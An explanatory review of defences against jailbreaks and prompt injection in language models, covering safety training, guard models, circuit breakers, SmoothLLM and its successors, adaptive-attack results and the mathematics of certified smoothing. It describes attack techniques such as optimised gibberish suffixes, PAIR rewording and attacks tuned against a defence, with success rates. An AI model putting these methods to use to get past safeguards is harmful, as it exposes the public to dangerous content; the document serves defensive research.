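# Safety defences for individual language models, and their limits in systems of interacting agents

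## What does a defence built around one language model protect against?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and the text a user sends them is called the prompt. Because the training text covers subjects such as weapons, fraud and computer intrusion, a model can often write about them in usable detail, and its developer has to keep that detail from people who would use it to do harm. A model-level defence is a safeguard that sees only the inputs, outputs or internal states of one language model. Well-known examples are SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to a prompt, and Llama Guard, which labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. These defences address two threats: users who try to get forbidden content out of the model, and outsiders who plant instructions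 in something the model reads.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

The earliest safeguard is the model's training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the replies they preferred. If raters consistently prefer refusals to harmful requests, the model learns to refuse them. Developers add adversarial training, in which they devise attacks and train the model to refuse those too. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes both methods as improving but imperfect, because human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete and attackers keep finding inputs that the training did not cover.

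Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced the gaps to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because the training that teaches a model to refuse also teaches it to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make those aims conflict with refusing. Generalisation is mismatched because a model acquires its general abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some inputs, such as encoded text, that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts the researchers tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 prompts taken from the developers' safety tests.

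Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two causes and hypothesizes that attack techniques may succeed in combination even when a model resists each one alone. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the first cause lies in what the training rewards and the second may grow as a model gains abilities that its safety training does not cover.

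### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or a tool's output, to divert the model from the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by their adversary. A jailbreaker works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to obtain content that could harm the public, while an injector works against the user, whose files or private data are the usual target.

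Some sources use "prompt injection" broadly. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) follows the security organisation OWASP in treating a jailbreak as one form of prompt injection, and Bengio and colleagues apply the term to any input designed to get round safeguards. According to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers using prompt injection in this broad sense succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. The narrower sense is more useful here because jailbreaks and prompt injections enter a system by different routes.

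Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for them in July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 expert-guided ones against four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, which included biological weapons and cyberattacks. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro; the expert-guided search found 385 and 231. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models therefore resisted common, fixed techniques, but the tests left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, so it is still unknown how they would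 fare against a patient attacker.

### Where a defence can sit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless, though it shares most of its words with a harmful one. A defence can act on it at five points before the user receives an answer.

An input guard may check a prompt before the language model reads it. Meta's PromptGuard is an example of a guard model, a separate model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The operator can block whatever the guard model flags.

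The operator can also alter the prompt, most simply through the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses a typical one as a baseline, which tells the model to answer harmful, illegal or unethical requests with a refusal or a safe alternative. Self-Reminder, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes it, places reminders to behave responsibly before and after the user's question. RPO appends a fixed string that an algorithm has tuned against known attacks. SmoothLLM also alters the prompt, but it perturbs the text instead of adding advice.

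Adding defensive text to a prompt requires almost no extra resources, but the evidence that it works is poor. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences of this kind against prompt injection, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's task after the untrusted material. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, but more than 95% did when the researchers searched for new attacks with the defence in place. Against RPO, which targets jailbreaks, 96% or 98% of attacks succeeded, depending on the search method. Much the same kinds of attack worked with these defences as without them.

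A third place is the model itself. Refusal training works there, and so do circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their complaint about refusal training was that it leaves the harmful ability intact behind the refusal, so that an attack which gets past the refusal gets everything. Circuit breakers act on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The developer collects one set of harmful examples and one set of ordinary ones, and trains a modified copy of the model to make this quantity small:

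a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖s − s′‖

Here h is the original model's representation of a harmful example and h′ is the modified model's representation of the same example; s and s′ are the corresponding representations of an ordinary example. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the modified model, when it processes harmful text, away from the state in which the original would have continued writing it. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text the same. The weight a starts high and falls during training while b rises from zero, until the two are equal.

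On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, this cut the average success rate of nine kinds of attack and of plain harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's score on a test of general conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues expected the protection to hold against attacks nobody had yet devised, since the internal state behind a harmful reply should be the same whichever prompt led to it. But Nasr and colleagues trained a second model to write attacks against the defence and reached 100% success on HarmBench, the same collection of harmful requests Zou and colleagues had used. The earlier figures are still a fair measure of the attacks they covered, but the claim that the method works regardless of the attack is hard to maintain.

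Fourth, a defence can read the model's activations, without changing them, while the model works on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that screens every conversation with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. The system passes suspicious conversations to a check that uses more compute.

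The last defence is the output guard, which checks the reply before the user receives it. Llama Guard can be used for this. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it, because context can change how harmful a reply looks. A reply about cleaning products, for example, may look innocent until it is read with the question that prompted it, or may look suspicious only when read alone.

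Other authors classify these defences slightly differently. Luo and Han add a stage at which a second model can revise a risky reply instead of blocking it, and *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), puts the system prompt in its own category. Luo and Han tested 15 defences from three of these categories against 19 attacks and found no single best one, though some combinations worked well with little effect on ordinary use. Combining safeguards so that one may catch what another misses is called defence in depth.

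### How researchers score attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the harmful output or action. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Luo and Han distinguish the average success rate over all attempts from the share of harmful goals achieved in at least one attempt. They use the second measure in their own tests. When they sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the older model GPT-3.5, it answered 46% of them within five tries and 67% within 80. For Vicuna, an open model with weaker safety training, the figure rose from 58% to 98%. Researchers also mostly rely on another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and it can both miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. For these reasons, success rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

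A false refusal occurs when a defence blocks a harmless request or reply, such as a question about which cleaning products not to mix. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and researchers measure how many of them a defended model refuses. The share of all traffic that a guard blocks is not a measure of false refusals, because it includes harmful requests and replies that the guard was right to block.

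An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In the results above, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 1% to over 95% against added prompt text, and from single figures to 100% against circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues regard only the adaptive result as evidence of robustness, in line with the long-standing assumption in computer security that an attacker knows how the system works. A low success rate for old attacks is still somewhat useful to an operator whose users mostly copy prompts from the internet.

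An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute how each change to the input would affect them. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be just text or may include the model's probabilities for each word. A black-box attacker can still develop an attack on an open model and use it on a closed one. Xu and colleagues apply the same distinction to defenders. A company that rents a model over the internet can filter or alter its inputs and outputs, but it needs white-box access to retrain the model or read its activations.

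### Four tests for a defence

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, the paper that introduced SmoothLLM, set out four properties that any defence against jailbreaks should have.

- **Attack mitigation.** The defence should stop the attack in experiments and also provably, and it should withstand adaptive attacks.
- **Non-conservatism.** It should leave the model useful. A model that never answers is perfectly safe, and so is one whose prompts have had every character replaced.
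- **Efficiency.** It should avoid retraining the model and should need few extra runs of it per question.
- **Compatibility.** It should work with any model, whatever its design and whether or not its parameters are public.

The first two criteria, stopping attacks and preserving ordinary use, conflict, and most of the practical argument about defences is over how much of one to give up for the other. The last two, cost and compatibility, determine who can use a defence at all. A system prompt costs little and works with nearly every chatbot, but it is poor at stopping attacks. Circuit breakers preserve ordinary use and add nothing to the cost of each answer, but they require retraining and access to the model's parameters. Cost and false refusals can make a defence impractical even if it stops attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added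 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use in practice.

### From one model to several

All four tests concern one model answering one user, but many newer products use agents or multi-agent systems. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions.

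An office might use a multi-agent system to organise a staff trip. A planner agent splits the job into parts, a researcher agent reads hotel websites and reports prices, and an executor agent makes the booking and pays. Only the executor handles payments, and it may never see the websites. A guard around one agent monitors only that agent's inputs and outputs. A system-level defence monitors or limits what passes between the agents, their tools and their shared memory.

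The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the effectiveness of safeguards becomes uncertain when models interact with other models, tools and environments. The amount of protection lost in a group depends on how much the individual models had to begin with, so the evidence on single models comes before the question of groups.

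## How does SmoothLLM use random changes to a prompt to block jailbreaks?

SmoothLLM runs a language model on several copies of a user's prompt, each with small random changes, and takes a vote over the replies. Robey and colleagues published it in October 2023 and revised their paper in June 2024. They designed it against one class of jailbreak, the optimised suffix, which is a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. A search program finds the string, which usually looks like gibberish to a person.

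Robey and colleagues noticed that these suffixes are fragile. When they randomly changed between 5% and 20% of the characters in suffixes that worked on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, the attack success rate fell by at least half at nearly every setting. Ordinary writing is less fragile, since a sentence with a few wrong letters usually still makes sense to a person or a language model. SmoothLLM exploits this difference, and its mathematical guarantee assumes it.

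### The algorithm

The operator chooses how many copies of the prompt to make (N), what percentage of the characters to alter in each copy (q), and what share of harmful replies decides the vote (γ, the margin). SmoothLLM then takes five steps.

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q% of the characters in each. An *insert* adds a random character after each chosen character, a *swap* replaces each chosen character with a random one, and a *patch* replaces one unbroken run of characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence has no way of telling where a suffix begins or whether there is one.
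2. It runs the model on every copy, which gives N replies.
3. A judge, which is a separate program, marks each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
4. It averages the marks. If the average is greater than γ, the verdict is "harmful"; otherwise it is "harmless". The usual margin is 1/2, so a tie counts as harmless.
5. It picks at random one of the replies whose mark agrees with the verdict, and sends that reply to the user.

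Because of the last step, the basic version of SmoothLLM returns a harmful reply when harmful replies win the vote. This follows from the design of randomised smoothing, an older technique for image classifiers that adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label.

There is also a practical reason not to block every reply the judge marks as harmful. In the suffix tests, the judge was only a list of stock refusal phrases, and any reply without one was marked as harmful. This included helpful answers to innocent questions, so blocking every marked reply would block nearly everything. An operator with an accurate judge could withhold the harmful replies, but the judge would then be working as an output guard.

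### A worked example

Suppose a user asks, "What time does the library shut?" The question has 32 characters. If q is 10%, SmoothLLM rounds 3.2 down and alters three of them. The three methods might produce these copies:

- Swap: "Wh4t time does thR library shkt?"
- Insert: "What tkime does t9he library shut%?"
- Patch: "What time does the li#Q7ry shut?"

SmoothLLM loses accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a user asks when a building closes, N is five, and the judge is accurate. All five replies are harmless, so the average is 0 and the user receives one of them at random. If four replies give the closing time and the fifth asks which building the user means, the user has a one in five chance of getting the unhelpful reply.

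Suppose another user sends a harmful request with an optimised suffix, and the changes break the suffix in four of the five copies. The marks might be 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. This is below 1/2, so the user receives one of the four refusals. With a single altered copy, the attack would have had a one in five chance of succeeding. But if the suffix survives in three copies, the average is 0.6 and the user receives one of the three harmful replies.

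Robey and colleagues also describe a variant intended to recover the lost accuracy. It sets γ to (N−1)/N, which is 4/5 in this example, so the verdict is "harmful" only if all five replies are harmful. After a "harmless" verdict, the variant runs the model on the library user's original prompt and returns that reply. On a test of instruction following, this variant did as well as the undefended model.

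The variant's success against attacks is harder to explain. If the changes break a suffix in every copy, the verdict is "harmless", and the model then receives the attack intact. Attacks should then succeed about as often as they do without a defence, yet the reported success rates are close to those of the basic version. Robey and colleagues do not explain this, so the variant's results deserve less weight than the others.

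### What the original tests found

Without a defence, optimised suffixes succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and about 51% of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both success rates to under 1% when it used swaps and more than six copies. With only two copies and swaps altering 10% of the characters, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1%. Two copies work this well partly because a tie counts as harmless, so the attack has to succeed on both. Using patches instead of swaps was less effective, with rates of 39.8% and 11.0%.

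With four or fewer copies of the prompt, altering 20% of the characters sometimes produced a higher attack success rate than altering fewer. The model often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the judge mistakenly counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. An operator still has to keep q low enough for an ordinary prompt to keep its meaning.

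SmoothLLM was much less effective against fluent attacks, which reword a harmful request in ordinary prose and so don't depend on a fragile string of characters. The usual test is a program called PAIR, which uses a second language model to reword the request. When SmoothLLM used ten copies of the prompt and altered 5% of the characters in each, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5.

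A perplexity filter is a simpler defence against suffixes, since it needs no copies of the prompt and no vote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and gibberish scores very high. The filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. In Robey and colleagues' comparison, the filter and SmoothLLM each kept the success rate of suffix attacks to at most 1% on all four models. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that a filter could catch every suffix attack in their test while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless prompts.

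The perplexity filter barely helps against fluent attacks on most models. PAIR still succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 43% on GPT-4. Hase and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most attacks of other kinds rejected harmless prompts at a similar or higher rate. An operator worried only about gibberish suffixes would still do better with a perplexity filter than with SmoothLLM, because it takes less computation and barely affects ordinary use. The argument for SmoothLLM depends on its partial success against fluent attacks.

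### The cost to ordinary users

Robey and colleagues measured how much SmoothLLM reduced accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. At 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and to 64.3% with swaps. Patches preserved accuracy best but had protected least against suffixes in the two-copy test, so it is misleading to quote the best protection and the best accuracy together.

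SmoothLLM also needs N replies for every prompt. Robey and colleagues argue that this is little computation compared with the attack, because finding a suffix takes about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes or more, while a defended reply takes about four seconds. But an attacker has to find each suffix only once, whereas the operator has to generate the extra replies for every prompt, including those from users who mean no harm.

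### Rewriting the prompt

To keep the vote without the loss of accuracy, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) proposed a gentler way to vary the prompt in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Their method, SemanticSmooth, has the model rewrite each copy instead of adding typing errors. The model does this in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs into the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating the prompt, summarising it, paraphrasing it or changing its layout.

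Each kind of rewriting suits some prompts better than others. A spelling correction changes much of a gibberish suffix but little of a well-written attack. A summary may remove the fictional story around a harmful request, leaving a plain request that the model refuses, but it may also remove a detail that an innocent user needed. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewriting for each prompt, and rewarded it when the model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. The trained network tended to choose summaries and layout changes for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts.

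Ji and colleagues tested both defences on Vicuna, using PAIR prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended model. Of these, 46% still succeeded against SmoothLLM with swaps and 20% against SemanticSmooth. Accuracy on a test of instruction following fell from 46.8% with no defence to 18.7% with SmoothLLM and 44.2% with SemanticSmooth. Most of SemanticSmooth's advantage came from the trained network that chooses its rewritings. With random choices instead, 44% of the attacks succeeded and accuracy was 30.7%.

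The network had an advantage in this test because its training examples included other PAIR prompts and other questions from the same instruction test. A third attack was absent from the training, so it better shows how the network handles unfamiliar prompts. SemanticSmooth let 26% of those prompts through, compared with 56% for SmoothLLM with swaps, so some of what the network learned carried over to the new attack.

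When Vicuna paraphrased a prompt with a gibberish suffix, it often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction. Ji and colleagues asked participants which of two such paraphrases matched a given reply. The participants chose correctly 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The suffixes evidently mean something to the model, and a paraphrase can preserve that meaning. This may be why paraphrasing alone still let 12% of suffix attacks through on Vicuna, compared with 4% for summarising.

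### Adding noise inside the model

RESTA, a defence by Hase and colleagues, alters the numbers that the model derives from the prompt rather than the text itself. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. RESTA makes ten copies of the embeddings for the user's part of the prompt and adds different random noise to each. The model then predicts the first token of the reply from each copy. RESTA adds the most common prediction to all ten copies and chooses the next token in the same way.

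RESTA stops voting after 20 tokens, and the model completes the reply from the clean prompt. This saves computation and works because a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. RESTA also needs no judge, but unlike SmoothLLM, it needs white-box access to the model.

Stronger noise blocks more jailbreaks but makes the model less useful. PAIR prompts succeeded 84.1% of the time on undefended Vicuna and 65.8% with SmoothLLM. Light noise reduced the success rate to 50%, while accuracy on an instruction-following test fell only from 47% to 44.4%. Stronger noise reduced the success rate to 30.4%, but accuracy fell to 27.5%, not much better than SmoothLLM's 24%. For these attacks, the best trade-off came from noise that changed each embedding's length but not its direction, which fits the researchers' idea that the direction carries much of a token's meaning.

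RESTA therefore improves on SmoothLLM at both settings, but it cannot stop most fluent attacks without a large loss of accuracy. Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on fixed attack prompts from a public collection, so their results do not show how it would fare against an adaptive attack.

### Disrupting and then repairing the prompt

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (May 2026) combined SmoothLLM's random changes with SemanticSmooth's rewriting. They argued that SmoothLLM's altered prompts are unlike anything in a model's training, so the model may respond to them unpredictably. Their method first changes characters or whole words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of the seven SemanticSmooth operations. The repair turns the copy back into normal text but may not restore the original wording.

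A judge then marks each reply as an acceptance or a refusal. If most are refusals, the user receives one of them at random. If most are acceptances, the model answers the original prompt, which is the reverse of the puzzling step in SmoothLLM's variant. This lets the model answer harmless prompts without the random changes, but it also receives the unaltered version of any attack that gets mostly acceptances.

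Lin and colleagues included changes to whole words because character changes do little against fluent attacks. In tests on Vicuna with ten copies of each prompt and a tenth of the text altered, suffix attacks succeeded 3% to 10% of the time with character changes and 17% to 26% with word changes. PAIR succeeded 72% to 78% of the time with character changes and 50% to 60% with word changes. The defence picks between the two kinds of change at random because the type of attack isn't known in advance.

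They also re-tested several older defences, including erase-and-check, which searches parts of the prompt for signs of an attack. The table gives the results on Vicuna, in per cent. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates (lower is better), and the last is accuracy on an instruction-following test (higher is better). "Mixed" is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, and "adaptive PAIR" is PAIR aimed directly at the defended model.

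| Defence | Suffix | PAIR | Mixed | Adaptive PAIR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | – | 38.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 96 | 80 | 98 | 37.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 37 | 12 | 19.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 60 | 19.8 |
| SemanticSmooth, trained choice | 2.2 | 22 | 44 | 28 | 35.4 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 3.4 | 36 | 51 | 40 | 30.5 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, trained choice | 0 | 20 | 38 | 22 | 36.7 |

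SmoothLLM let about half of the PAIR attacks through, much as in the original tests, while roughly halving accuracy. It also did worse against suffixes than the original paper reported for Vicuna, reducing their success rate on Qwen2.5, a newer open model, only from 19.4% to 12.0%. The fragility SmoothLLM depends on may therefore be weaker in some models than in the two where Robey and colleagues observed it.

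Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing has the best overall balance in the table, but its lead over SemanticSmooth is small when both use a trained network to choose the rewriting. The difference is two percentage points against PAIR. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the rewriting and the trained choice, and that the random damage adds a little. Erase-and-check stopped more PAIR attacks than either method and reduced accuracy about as much as SmoothLLM did.

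The new method is also slower. A reply took 7.7 seconds with ten copies of the prompt and 0.7 seconds with a single run. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and still kept the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama 2 at or below 1%, so an operator concerned mainly with suffix attacks could use just two.

### Attacks aimed at the defence

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive suffix attack, meaning one designed to get past this defence. The usual search program has to calculate how changes in the input affect the model's output, and SmoothLLM's random edits and vote make that calculation impossible. They therefore ran the search on a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM and tried the resulting suffixes on the real system. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. This is evidence against only one indirect method of attack, and a closer stand-in or a different kind of search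 might still succeed.

Lin and colleagues instead let PAIR work directly against each defended model. On Vicuna, its success rate rose slightly, from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 20% to 22% against Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing with the trained choice. However, they did not adapt the mixed attack, which had got past their defence more often than PAIR on three of the four models they tested. They also left out suffix attacks because, they argued, the search for a suffix cannot work through their defence, although Robey and colleagues had already shown how to try such an attack on a stand-in.

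Ji and colleagues found a larger effect in 2024. PAIR succeeded against SemanticSmooth on Vicuna 34% of the time when it attacked the defended model directly, compared with 20% for the fixed prompts. The true gap is probably wider, because the fixed prompts had all succeeded against the undefended model, whereas in the adaptive test PAIR succeeded only 76% of the time even with no defence.

The attacks in all three papers were existing programs with modest changes, whereas Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker specifically to defeat circuit breakers. Without a comparable test of smoothing, we can't tell whether the small increases that Lin and colleagues report reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

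### Evidence on newer models

Most of these results come from old and small models. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 have 7 billion parameters, Vicuna has 7 or 13 billion depending on the paper, and GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date.

SmoothLLM did less well in the few tests on newer models. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced the success rate of a multi-message attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 91% to 79%. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), the success rate of another attack on Llama-3-8B rose from 86% to 95% with SmoothLLM in place. Both papers introduce new attacks, so the researchers had an interest in showing that existing defences fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most recent model in any of these smoothing tests, and Google has since replaced it.

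The protection smoothing could add to a current model depends on how well the model already resists attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for withstanding PAIR without smoothing. Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 scored 20. If each score is the percentage of attacks resisted, and smoothing halves the number that succeed, as it roughly did on Vicuna, it would stop two more attacks in every hundred on Claude 4.5, while reducing accuracy and using more computing for every user. On Gemini 3, it would stop 40 more, but another 40 would still succeed.

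## What do the mathematical guarantees for smoothing prove?

A certificate is a proof that a defence works against every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has tried. Smoothing became known for provable safety through its use with image classifiers, where the proof assumes nothing about the classifier. The proofs for language models assume that the attack is fragile, so they only apply to fragile attacks.

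### The original guarantee for images

An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "cat". An attacker can often change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing, the method on which SmoothLLM is modelled, chooses the label by a vote over noisy copies of the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that this method stops such attacks up to a certain size.

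The proof works because a small attack barely changes the set of noisy copies. If the classifier labels nearly all noisy copies of the original picture "cat", it must also label most noisy copies of the attacked picture "cat", since the two sets overlap heavily. When the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, no attack smaller than R can change the result:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

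Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the copies "cat", R is about 0.64. An attack of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by about 3% each.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p and σ alone cannot guarantee a larger R. They had to estimate p by sampling, and used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to keep the risk of a wrong certificate to at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier labelled 67% of all pictures correctly, and 49% of all pictures were both correctly labelled and certified against attacks of size 0.5. For attacks of size 3, the highest certified figure was 12%.

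### Why text needs a different proof

A language model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, and many different replies can be acceptable. SmoothLLM partly removes this difference by using a judge to label each reply harmful or harmless, so the defence can count the labels.

The size of the attack is a bigger problem. The image proof covers small changes to a picture, but a jailbreaker doesn't need to keep changes small or hidden. In the Llama 2 attacks that Robey and colleagues studied, the suffix averaged 95 of the prompt's 168 characters, so a certificate against changes to a few characters would not cover such attacks.

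Robey and colleagues instead made the simplifying assumption that the attack suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters are changed. A suffix with k = 5 would still work after any four changes and fail after any five.

### The formula for defence success

The defence success probability is the chance that SmoothLLM returns a harmless reply to a given attack. Let α be the chance that the model's reply to one randomly altered copy is harmless. With N copies and the usual margin of 1/2, the defence succeeds if at least half the replies are harmless, so the calculation is the same as for tossing a biased coin N times:

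defence success probability = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence succeeds about 99.4% of the time. With an α of 0.4, it succeeds only about 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. With 20 copies, the first figure rises to 99.9% and the second falls to 24%. Voting therefore helps only if single copies are usually harmless.

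The k-unstable assumption makes it possible to calculate α. If SmoothLLM swaps M characters in a prompt of m characters, and the suffix has s characters, the chance that exactly i of the swaps fall in the suffix is

C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

α is the chance that at least k characters in the suffix end up different. The full calculation allows for the possibility that a random replacement happens to match the original character. (The formula that Robey and colleagues printed has M in place of s in the first term, which is a mistake.)

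The defence success probability depends heavily on k. With Robey and colleagues' average lengths for Llama 2, altering 10% of 168 characters means 16 swaps, about nine of which fall in the suffix. Ten copies then give a defence success probability of 99% if k is 8 (α is about 0.78), but only 34% if k is 10 (α is about 0.39). The operator could make up for a higher k by altering more characters, but would first have to know k, which depends on both the attack and the model.

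Fluent attacks don't fit the assumption, because they have no separate suffix to break. The smallest k that stops such an attack may be so large that the whole prompt becomes unreadable, and changing that many characters would also ruin ordinary users' prompts. SmoothLLM's partial success against PAIR is therefore an experimental result that the certificate does not explain.

### Allowing for attacks that survive

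Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. They generated attacks from 500 harmful requests, using both PAIR and a search for suffixes, and measured how often the attacks succeeded as they changed more characters. The success rate fell steadily and then levelled off above zero. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, called (k, ε)-unstable, under which an attack with at least k changed characters may still succeed, but with a probability of at most ε. This gives a lower limit for α:

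α ≥ (1 − ε) × the chance that at least k of the changes fall in the suffix

The chance in the second factor comes from the same counting formula as before. To choose k and ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted a curve to the measured success rates:

success rate after i changes = a · e^(−b·i) + c

The exponential term would arise if a few characters were essential to the attack and each change had the same chance of hitting one of them. The constant c is the share of attacks that succeed however many characters change. For one set of suffix attacks on Llama 2, with the random changes made in patches, the fitted values were a = 0.1650, b = 0.1121 and c = 0.0427. The curve gives a success rate of about 0.097 after ten changes, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra set k to 10 and ε to 0.10. The curve never falls below c, so no value of k would justify an ε below about 0.043.

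They also give the example of an organisation that wants a 95% probability of defending Llama 2 against suffix attacks and will accept an ε of 0.05. Their curve for swaps gives k = 6, and they recommend ten copies. By their formula, two copies would already give 99.5% for the prompt lengths in the example. The guarantee therefore depends much more on whether ε is right than on the number of copies.

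One reason to doubt the estimates of ε is that the formula needs a value for each attack, while the curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose 10% of altered copies still get a harmful reply. If every attack has a 10% chance of surviving in each copy, a vote over ten copies lets through about one attempt in 7,000. But if one attack in ten survives in every copy and the rest never do, voting makes no difference, and one attack in ten still gets through. The average is the same in both cases. Averaging also means that a smooth curve does not rule out the original assumption, since the curve could come from many k-unstable suffixes with different values of k.

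The other reason for doubt is that the fitted curve for patches gives a success rate of only about 21% even with no characters changed. Either the curve fits poorly near zero, or many of the attacks never worked on Llama 2. If many never worked, nearly half of the attacks that did would still work after ten character changes, and an ε of 0.10 would be far too low for them.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that each curve holds only for one combination of model, attack and type of change, and that an operator would have to measure a new curve for any other. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than the suffix attacks' and levelled off higher, so a guarantee against it would need a larger k or ε. Their certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the random copies. The curves are fitted to known attacks, and a new attack could have a quite different curve.

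### A bound for any kind of smoothing

Lin and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would cover every smoothing method that takes a majority vote, including their own Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. Their theorem says that the defence fails with a probability of at most ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

Here ε is the failure rate of the whole defence, whereas Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the same letter for the success rate of a single altered copy. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard 1963 result about averages of independent random events. For the vote, it implies that the number of harmless replies falls t or more below its expected value, αN, with a probability of at most e^(−2t²/N). Setting this bound equal to ε gives t, and the condition on α then ensures that a shortfall smaller than t still leaves at least half the replies harmless.

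Lin and colleagues call the bound tight and the condition required, but their proof shows only that the condition is sufficient. With ten copies and an ε of 0.05, the bound requires an α of about 0.89, while about 0.70 is enough under the exact binomial formula. At an α of 0.89, the defence would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The table compares the α needed for a 95% defence success probability under each method.

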